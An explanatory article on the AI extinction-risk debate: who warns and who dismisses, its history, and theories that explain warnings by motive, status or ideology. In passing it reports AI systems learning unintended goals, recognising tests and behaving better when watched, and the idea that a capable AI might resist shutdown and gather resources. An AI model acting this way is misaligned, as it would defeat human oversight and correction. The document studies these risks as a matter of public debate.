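# Who Warns of AI Catastrophe and Why: Motives, Status and Trust in the AI Risk Debate

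## Who warns of AI catastrophe and who disputes it

The AI risk debate is about whether advanced AI could kill people on a vast scale or permanently end human control of the future. Computer scientists have raised the possibility since the 1950s, and politicians, investors and much of the public have argued about it since 2023. Some builders of the most capable systems say the danger is real and close. Others in the field call it speculative, and some critics also say the warnings help to sell products or distract from the harm AI does today. People now argue about who is speaking and what they stand to gain nearly as much as they argue about the technology.

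### Definitions and the core warning

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity goes extinct or is permanently disempowered. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, sorted dangers in *Existential Risks* (2002) by how many people they reach and whether the victims can recover. A recession is local and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning it would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, since humanity could eventually recover.

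*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than extinction. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one of the largest AI models will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A person can take such a risk very seriously and still think that talk of extinction is nonsense.

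The core warning is roughly that companies are on course to build systems more capable than people, with no reliable way to check what goals those systems have acquired. On this view, systems with the wrong goals may be able to resist correction, leaving people no second chance to get them right.

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it automatically and repeatedly until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing in its goals line by line, and more than one goal can produce the same score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, gives an example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, they had no way to tell whether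 it was learning to fetch the coin or to reach that spot. Researchers call a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what people intended. Misalignment gets harder to catch as systems improve, because models now regularly recognise test questions as tests, and their good behaviour in those tests then reveals less about how they behave in use.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining it extremely costly or impossible. They list three conditions for active loss of control: the systems can undermine human control, they tend to use that capability, and people have deployed them where they have the opportunity to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also describes a passive kind, which can happen without any AI misbehaving, when people hand important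 decisions to AI because of competitive pressure or because they trust its judgement.

Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Some think extinction is plausible, while others reply that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Both sides are mostly arguing about systems that do not exist yet, though current systems have moved closer to them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not work alone for long enough to cause loss of control. By September, the Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* was describing "breathtaking leaps" in autonomy within a single year.

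People in the field often summarize their view as p(doom), their stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. These estimates are less comparable than they look because they cover different outcomes and time frames. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the same range as Hinton's odds of an AI-driven catastrophe, which is a wider category. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said 25 percent, but for things going "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says more than 10 percent for extinction within ten years. Axios adds that inside a laboratory, a figure like 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Hardly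 anyone outside would interpret the same figure that way if it came from an aircraft maker.

### The groups

| Group | Examples | View of the risk | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano | Loss of control could come within years | Slower development and better methods of control |
| Company leaders who warn while building | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman | Severe risks alongside enormous benefits | Global priority for the risk; Amodei also wants compulsory vetting |
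| Academic pioneers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Extinction is a real possibility | Attention on a par with pandemics and nuclear war |
| AI ethics community | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru | Runaway AI is speculative; present harms are urgent | Accountability for discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses |
| Technical sceptics | Gary Marcus | Serious misuse, but no realistic route to extinction | Attention to cyberattacks and disinformation |
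| Accelerationists | Marc Andreessen | Exaggerated, and delay is costly | Fast development with few restrictions |
| Military and government users | Emil Michael | Manageable | Markets, and cooperation between industry and government |

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and organisations whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI. Many of its members came through online rationalist forums or effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The community is less united than outsiders tend to think. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 of these experts, found that many held the standard view, in which the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but that more of them opposed parts of it than the interviewer had expected.

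Safety researchers and the AI companies are closely connected. Hubinger works for Anthropic. Christiano once ran alignment research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and later led safety work at a US government AI centre. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. That month, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In July, well over a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter urging the US government to build tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

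Their employers also take different public positions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Amodei differs from the rest of the industry in wanting the government to vet the most advanced systems before release. Altman, who runs OpenAI, signed an extinction warning in 2023. Asked in 2026 about public unease, he blamed it partly on the industry's failure to explain what AI will do for people.

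Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could talk freely about the risks. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which sets out both sides of the extinction question and makes no policy recommendations.

The AI ethics community focuses on harm that is already happening, such as biased hiring software, surveillance and badly paid data work. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) mapped its dispute with the AI safety community, while warning that the usual descriptions of both camps are caricatures. They trace much of the dispute to one factual disagreement. Safety researchers generally think that somebody will eventually be able to build agents beyond all human control, while ethics researchers put the chance of this in the foreseeable future at close to zero. This leads the two sides to disagree about funding,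 urgency and even whether the other is arguing in good faith. Ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction draws money and regulators' attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. Safety researchers reply that they have heard no sound argument for dismissing the danger, and that fixing only today's harms may be futile if catastrophe follows. Yet both groups distrust AI companies and support many of the same policies.

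They also use the word "safety" differently. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares a 2022 White House blueprint, which treated discrimination as a safety matter, with a Californian bill concerned mainly with mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could be safe by either definition and unsafe by the other. At a 2023 summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked whether an abusive partner's deepfake pictures are not "existential" for the woman they threaten.

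Marcus, an AI researcher, objects on different grounds. According to The Next Web, he told Business Insider that he worries about cyberattacks and disinformation but knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills every human. He comes close to accepting the risk of catastrophe as California defines it, but rejects the risk as Bostrom defines it.

Accelerationists want AI sooner and with few restrictions. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that a machine has no wish to kill anyone and that companies should be free to build as fast as they can. Accelerationists often call their opponents doomers, a mostly dismissive label for people who think AI catastrophe is likely. They also differ over what to speed up. The programmer Vitalik Buterin, for example, gives priority to technologies that protect people.

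Michael, the chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, said in September 2026 that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and that the free market, industry collaboration and engagement with government could reduce the harms. Two senators were more alarmed. Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, promised a bill to pause AI development.

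### From Wiener to the surge of 2026

Alan Turing told an audience in 1951 that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control", as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The mathematician Norbert Wiener developed the worry in more detail in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He began with a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Such a machine acts faster than people can follow, he argued, so their criticism may come too late. People should therefore be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. His most serious example was a machine trained for nuclear war. Since nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, its designers would have to use war games. If the scoring rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if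 the country did not survive.

The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker and friend of Turing's, supplied the idea of runaway improvement. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Most of what safety researchers now work on is how to meet that condition. Good nevertheless supported building the machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by declaring that the survival of man depends on its early construction. He also thought it would probably arrive within the twentieth century,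 but it did not.

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom ranked sudden routes to extinction by his rough sense of their probability. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind nanotechnology, nuclear war and the chance that the world is a simulation that somebody switches off. Institutions concerned with such risks appeared in the same decade. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In the United States, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, whose stated aim was to reduce catastrophic risk from an intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). Forums such as LessWrong grew up around the same people. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought these concerns to general readers in 2014.

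ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought the debate into the news. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), calling on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter urged governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause, but it did not call for a halt to AI research in general. The first 1,100 or so signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and, as Fortune (2023) noted, the heads of two AI companies; the total later passed 31,000. The letter warned of lost jobs and propaganda as well as loss of control, and it cited a well-known paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of language models. Ethics researchers still attacked it for dwelling on speculative risks while the industry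 was already doing harm.

The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed at release, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. Signing committed them to no particular policy. The organisers wanted to open up discussion and to show experts who took the risk seriously how many others did too. Signatories of a 2025 Future of Life Institute statement went much further, demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Over 134,000 people have signed that statement.

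Public attention surged in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew more than 100 million views on X within days. Jan Leike's very similar message on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg doubts that the argument had changed and thinks the audience had, since most Americans had by then turned against new data centres. He also points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because it keeps appearing. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so readers can't judge from the view count whether Coxon's warning was true.

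### Why people say it and whether it is true

A motive argument explains a belief or a public statement by what its holder gains from it. Such arguments are common in this debate, and people often move from asking why somebody made a claim to judging whether it is true. Bristow and colleagues list what technology companies gain from talk of extinction: it makes their products sound powerful, helps them recruit and attract investment, and may lead to rules that burden smaller rivals. But as some ethics researchers themselves argue, the companies get these benefits whether or not the danger is real, so the benefits cannot settle whether it is.

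Turing and Wiener had no AI company to promote, so the wish to sell AI products cannot explain where the worry about AI came from. It might still explain who repeats that worry now, and how loudly. People who dismiss the risk have interests too. When Michael spoke of a doom loop, his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of its models. The dispute may help explain his choice of words, but it is not evidence of whether AI can escape human control.

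How far a motive should lower trust in a claim is harder to judge, and depends partly on whether outsiders can check the claim. The response to Hubinger's post in September 2026 shows how easily people confuse why someone makes a claim with whether it is true. He put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios reported that many readers took the post for either a communications blunder or calculated marketing ahead of the company's share offering. Both are theories about his motive, and under either one his estimate could be too high, too low or about right.

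## Theories that explain the warnings by interest, status or social position

The readers who took Hubinger's post for marketing were applying the most popular theory about why people warn of AI catastrophe. Other theories attribute the warnings to a desire for status, to ideology, or to how close a person is to the technology. Most of these theories could explain why people dismiss the danger about as well as they explain why people warn of it.

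### Fear as advertising

The mildest form of the marketing theory comes from the media scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that investors have bet enormous sums on people using AI in every part of their thinking lives, and that the bet will pay off only if the technology seems powerful enough. People who believe a product might wipe out civilization will presumably also believe it can handle office email. Coxon had insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio replies that a risk can be real and a warning about it can still sell the product, whether or not the speaker intends it to. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar share offerings at the time.

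This version of the theory explains why warnings are useful to a company, but not why an individual would make them. Coxon, for instance, had just given up his job. The theory also has to show how the speaker benefits, and Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, suggests several ways this might happen in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch. In his account, alarm helps companies raise money and burden their rivals, but it is also an easy way to get attention, and it lets a company or a legislator play the saviour. Ng also describes a slower process that doesn't require anyone to lie, in which someone makes a mild remark about danger, gets some praise for it, makes a stronger one, and then feels bound to stay consistent.

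Warnings may also help companies by drawing attention away from present harms. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives point to a future harm so large that present harms look small, and present themselves as the only people who can prevent it. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, doubts that the executives agreed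 on this in a secret meeting and thinks they more likely saw that the story worked and kept using it.

The timing of the warnings is weak evidence of motive. They multiplied a few months after ChatGPT came out, and sincere alarm and deliberate distraction would both have produced a surge in 2023. Kayser-Bril's other comparison, with the nuclear power industry, is more useful. He notes that the industry always played down the catastrophes its reactors might cause, and he takes this to show how new the AI companies' approach is. It may instead mean that advertising one's own product as deadly is usually bad for business, in which case the warnings hurt the companies that make them.

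In *The Myth of AGI*, Alex Hanna applies the suspicion that such talk is a distraction to anyone who discusses the promise or threat of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people at nearly every intellectual task. Hanna advises asking which social or political problems the speaker wants to paper over. That is a reasonable question to ask about a chief executive, but asking it about everyone assumes that every speaker has such a motive, when some may simply think the threat is real.

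### Criti-hype

Some critics accuse the warners of credulity rather than greed. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". On this view, a critic who says a product will destroy society has accepted the seller's claims about how well it works and repeated them. Richard Seymour applies the term to Coxon and Hubinger in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), although he doesn't doubt that both believe what they say.

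Seymour's case depends on how people use the word "goal". He argues that a large language model is a fixed mathematical function with no inner life, so its "goals" are only regular patterns in its output. He thinks warners then mistake these goals for real causes that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on, and that criti-hype exploits this mistake. His argument is about machines rather than motives, so any reply should also be about machines. Safety researchers can reply that the label makes little difference, since Wiener's checkers program beat its programmer without wanting anything, and the coin-collecting agent ran to the wrong spot regardless of what the cause is called.

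Hype can do harm even if nobody intends to profit from it. According to Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), overstating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and has made inexperienced users more likely to accept wrong answers. People who exaggerate AI's abilities when warning about it may therefore add to its current misuse.

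Criti-hype also occurs outside AI companies. In Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, the hosts admit that their own technology desk is often fond of it. Academics, too, can build careers by attacking a fashionable technology. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel thinks that scholars who publicly denounce the harms of technology too often choose to study the latest hyped invention, even when hardly anyone uses it yet.

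### Baptists and bootleggers

Economists have an older theory of how conviction and profit work together. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained in 1983 how moral campaigners can help bring about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve its established firms. Yandle had joined a US government council in 1976 expecting to teach regulators economics. He was surprised to find that many of them already knew it, and that some companies were afraid of losing the costly rules they had to follow.

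His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers also supported them, because the laws removed their legal competition for the day. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

Yandle applied the theory to AI some forty years later in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. In May 2023 Altman had asked US senators for an agency that would license AI systems and could revoke the licences. Such an agency might shelter OpenAI from newcomers while OpenAI helped to set the standards for everyone, so Altman could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. Yandle did not claim to know which motive was stronger. Marc Andreessen went further in a 2023 essay for his investment firm, a16z, writing that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to foster panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. The R Street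 Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the same kind of alliance but adds that it need not be cynical.

The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory explains how a rule comes to exist and who makes money from it, but not whether the Baptists were right that drink ruins lives. They may have been, and Andreessen himself says that bootleggers exploit Baptists "even when the Baptists are right". The theory predicts that companies calling for regulation will back strict rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Researchers can test this against lobbying records, and OpenAI's opposition to California's 2024 AI safety bill counts against the simplest version of the theory.

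### Replies to the marketing theory

The most common reply is that the warnings came before the companies. Even leaving aside Turing and Wiener, Yudkowsky was writing about uncontrollable machines before DeepMind, the oldest of today's leading laboratories, was founded. Fear also helped create some of the companies. Seymour himself says it was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. These founders believed in the danger before they had a product, so the product cannot have caused their belief.

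The marketing theory also does not easily explain why the leaders of some large technology companies play down the danger. If warning of extinction reliably brought in money, most technology executives would do it. Yet Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the workings of AI to those of a microwave oven. Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI runs and has gained as much from the boom as anyone.

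A supporter of the theory could argue that young companies that need vast amounts of capital advertise how powerful their technology is, while companies with customers to reassure advertise how safe it is. Altman's record fits this fairly well. In February 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023, when ChatGPT was a huge success, he no longer thought everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention extinction at all. He may also have changed his mind or followed legal advice. Amodei's record is harder to fit. He published his most optimistic essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2024, when Anthropic was raising money, and he was warning of disaster in 2026 as the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

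The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, argues that the companies are at fault whether or not they believe their own warnings. If they believe their products might cause widespread harm, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people for the benefit of a few shareholders. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks may burst into flames, but that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

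This leaves out a belief that several of the companies' founders say they acted on, which is that somebody will build the technology anyway, so careful people should build it first. A person can hold that belief sincerely, but it deserves close scrutiny because it justifies what an ambitious engineer would have wanted to do anyway. One of Newport's readers replied to him by citing the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew that their product posed grave risks but kept selling it and hid what they knew. A company's staying in business is therefore weak evidence that its leaders see no danger.

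The interest theory also applies to people who play the danger down. Andreessen invests in technology companies and Huang sells them chips. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Academics have interests too. If grants and official attention move towards extinction risk, researchers who study discrimination get less of both, which gives them a stake as well as a fair point about priorities. Ng is unusually open about his sympathies, which lie with AI developers and open-source software, and says he would rather argue about a policy's effects than guess at anyone's motives.

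### Projection and standing

Other theories explain the warnings by how people see themselves. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that stories of AI takeover project an alpha-male psychology onto intelligence, and he developed the point in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that intelligence is skill at finding the means to reach a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In his view, humans combine intelligence with a taste for power because natural selection is competitive, but engineers have no need to give machines that taste. Andreessen similarly writes in the a16z essay that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will.

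Safety researchers reply that their warning doesn't depend on machines having a taste for power. A machine will do almost any task better if nobody switches it off and if it has more resources, so a capable planner might resist shutdown and gather resources as steps towards an ordinary goal. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. There may be reasons to doubt that real systems will plan in this way, but a diagnosis of male psychology isn't one of them. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, written by an investor for Point Nine, objects that Andreessen psychoanalysed worried people instead of addressing the issue. People who are calm about AI can project too. Someone who has prospered by backing or selling useful machines may find it natural to picture AI as another machine that does as it is told, like a toaster or a microwave.

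The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested another source for the image in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. Musk had imagined an AI that was assigned to pick strawberries and ended up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang remarked that companies already behave like this, pursuing a single measure of success and ignoring everything else. He argued that when technology executives try to imagine superintelligence, they imagine unrestrained capitalism. Nick Couldry makes a similar argument in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), pointing to a predatory computing power driven solely by profit.

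Chiang may well be right about why the story comes easily to executives, but that's an odd reason not to worry. A corporation that pursues profit at other people's expense and fights every attempt to restrain it is a real example of the problem safety researchers describe. The theory also doesn't account for Wiener, who came to the same concern by thinking about how war games are scored.

People whose status depends on being clever have their own reason to find AI threatening. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of the journalist Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete*, opens with a software engineer who dreads hearing his colleagues ask, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" Claude, Anthropic's model, then takes minutes to solve a problem that has stumped the whole team. The engineer doesn't mind getting the solution, but it bothers him that his colleagues no longer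 see him as an authority. Someone in his position might experience this loss of status as something close to the end of the world.

If experts warn about AI because it threatens their position, fear should be strongest among people whose skills AI copies best. But the theory could just as easily explain the opposite, because an expert can also defend a threatened position by insisting that the machine understands nothing. It explains neither reaction until someone works out when threatened experts become alarmed and when they dismiss AI. Besides, the engineer's story is about becoming replaceable, which would not lead him to predict extinction.

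Describing AI as dangerous can also raise the standing of the people who build it. The science writer Philip Ball says in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men who create things the rest of us cannot comprehend, and that the men now seem to believe it. On this view, they imply that AI is so dangerous because it is the product of their special genius. Andreessen makes the point by quoting John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." The role of saviour is attractive too, and the argument that careful people must build AI first gives the builders that role.

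Someone moved by this attraction should favour remedies that keep him at the centre of events. Amodei fits this prediction because he wants to keep building AI under government supervision, but Yudkowsky doesn't, since he wants everyone to stop AI research indefinitely. Hinton didn't need AI to be deadly to be important, because he had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks years before he left Google.

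Dismissing the danger also has social rewards. A person who calls others doomers presents himself as too sensible to be taken in by a panic. Whether a speaker loses respect by warning of the danger or by dismissing it depends on the office or university. Fieldwork can record which is true in a given place, as researchers have done in San Francisco.

### Ideology and apocalypse

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attribute the warnings to a shared worldview. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings through technology. Extropians and cosmists look forward to new kinds of mind spreading through space, and singularitarians expect superhuman machine intelligence fairly soon. The other three are the rationalists around Yudkowsky, the effective altruists, and the longtermists, who hold that effects on the distant future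 are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres set out the theory in a 2024 paper. As Anuja Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money and connections, and histories of eugenics, the movement to "improve" the human stock by controlling who has children. They concluded that the seven movements descend from eugenics by way of transhumanism, have many members in common, and still carry some of the old discriminatory attitudes. All seven also have an eschatology, a doctrine about the ultimate fate of humanity, in which AGI brings utopia if it behaves well and doom if it behaves badly. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres therefore traces AI's boosters and its doomers to common origins. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research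 institute, adds that people building AGI use the language of safety to evade accountability. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't share these worldviews.

If the TESCREAL theory is right, people who fear AI and people who want it faster should agree on a good deal, and they do. Ozy Brennan, who attacks the theory in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan adds that a medieval peasant would likewise notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common.

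Brennan objects that Gebru's co-author treats shared premises as shared beliefs. An effective altruist can accept the case for worrying about AI and reject transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real dispute is over facts. Someone who thinks AI might cause extinction within thirty years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about the climate. A longtermist could hold either view. The philosopher Toby Ord, a longtermist, puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand, and on longtermist principles even that risk would justify far more drastic climate policy than most governments have. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is more likely than climate change to kill everyone.

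The left-wing futurists James Hughes and Eli Sennesh wrote an essay treating the TESCREAL thesis as a conspiracy theory, and later discussed the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They share some of the criticisms of Silicon Valley's elites but think the thesis ignores the progressive wing of each of the seven philosophies. Brennan also mentions that Torres used to be a longtermist and that the subject is personal for Torres. This is also an argument about motive, and it weakens the thesis no more than talk of share offerings weakens Hubinger's estimate.

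Historical links to eugenics are a good reason to check these movements for eugenic values, but they can't show whether a trained system will resist correction. Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on this history. They point out that engineers test a product against its intended use, and that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Safety researchers have reached a similar conclusion because they find that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

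The religious reading is older. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, set it out in a 2008 article, *Apocalyptic AI*. His subjects included the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books promise that intelligent machines will create a kind of paradise. Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) extends the comparison to the pessimists and finds the same six steps in religious prophecy and AI doom: the world is in a fallen state, a prophet gives warning, a time of trials begins, humanity's survival is in doubt, a saviour intervenes, and a perfect age follows. In the AI version, the saviour is the researcher who works out how to give machines the right values. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. Andreessen calls the AI risk movement an apocalypse cult.

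The six steps also fit warnings about real dangers. Thelot illustrates the fifth with scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second, and asteroids do sometimes hit planets. Before 2020, epidemiologists were also telling a careless world that a pandemic was coming and that science would have to end it. A Wikipedia list that Thelot mentions supports a better argument. It records more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, and all those whose date has passed were wrong, so people have good reason to give little credit to a prophet who offers only conviction. The list is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because nobody would be around to record a prediction that came true.

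Andreessen asks what would falsify the claim that AI will kill everyone. He is right to ask, because forecasters are supposed to change their estimates, whereas believers in a prophecy tend to hold on to it whatever happens. Researchers can test parts of the claim, such as whether a model resists being switched off or behaves better when it detects that someone is watching. They can't run an experiment on extinction, so people who predict it should say which findings would lower their estimate.

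People who dismiss the danger have ideologies as well. Andreessen calls the development of AI a moral obligation to our children and says it may be the best thing civilization has ever created, a claim about as utopian as the pessimists' warnings are apocalyptic. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, the Marxist writer Nicolas Villarreal (2026) complains that otherwise hard-headed people on the left have let their opposition to the AI industry distort their estimates of what its machines can do. He thinks there is an AI bubble and does not take the laboratories' claims at face value, but he also thinks that AGI is coming.

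### Distance from the machine

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie explained certainty and doubt by social position rather than by greed or belief. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, he asked how anyone knew that a missile would land where its makers said. Because no country had ever fired one at an enemy across the North Pole, engineers had to infer its accuracy from test flights along other routes, tests of separate parts and mathematical models, and each inference involved judgement.

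MacKenzie drew the result as a curve of uncertainty against distance from the production of the knowledge. The people who produced the accuracy figures were fairly uncertain about them because they knew what had gone into them. Managers and military users who were loyal to the programme but took the figures from others were much less uncertain. Uncertainty rose again among people further away, who distrusted the institutions involved or were committed to a rival technology, such as the manned bomber. The dip in the middle is the certainty trough. MacKenzie meant the curve as a rough sketch and had not measured it.

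Applied to AI, the trough suggests that staff who train and test models will be less sure of controlling them than the executives who sell them or the officials who buy them. Outsiders who distrust the companies and researchers with a different approach to AI should also have doubts. The cases in this debate fit quite well. Hubinger works on keeping models under control and says that Anthropic has no plan for doing this with superintelligence. Michael, whose department is a customer, finds the risk manageable. Bender and Marcus are outside the companies and doubt much of what the companies say. But anyone can pick a few cases that fit, and testing the pattern requires surveys and interviews that cover each group properly.

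The two kinds of doubter also draw opposite conclusions about AI. MacKenzie's doubters all questioned whether a missile worked as its makers claimed, but AI insiders and outsiders doubt different things. An insider who doubts that a model will follow instructions may go on to fear catastrophe, while an outsider who doubts that the model is as capable as the company says will probably conclude that there is less to fear. So the trough predicts who will trust the systems, not who will expect disaster. Chief executives are hard to place on it. Amodei, for example, trained as a scientist and sits close to the research, but he also has to sell the product.

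The theory partly supports the common assumption, which Ball attacks, that the people who make AI know best, because they know things about the weaknesses of their own systems that others don't. But this doesn't make them authorities on what would happen if those systems failed. Training an AI doesn't teach anyone how governments, armies or biological laboratories would respond to a rogue one, and an estimate of the chance of extinction depends on those responses as much as on the AI itself.

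### How much a motive should count

A short calculation shows how a motive changes the strength of a warning as evidence. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, then hears a warning from an insider who has nothing to gain. The insider would give this warning with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not.

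Suppose the danger is real in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds, and the insider warns in 60 of those. She also warns in 90 of the 900 worlds where the danger isn't real. She is right in 60 of the 150 worlds where she warns, so after hearing her the reader should put the chance that the danger is real at 40 percent.

Now suppose the insider has shares to sell and so warns more readily, with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't. In 1,000 cases, that makes 80 true warnings and 540 false ones, so a warning raises the reader's estimate only from 10 percent to about 13. The same arithmetic applies to people who offer reassurance.

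| Speaker | Chance of saying this if the danger is real | Chance of saying this if it is not | Reader's estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider with nothing to gain, who warns | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Insider with a sales motive, who warns | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% |
| Expert with nothing to gain, who reassures | 0.4 | 0.9 | 5% |
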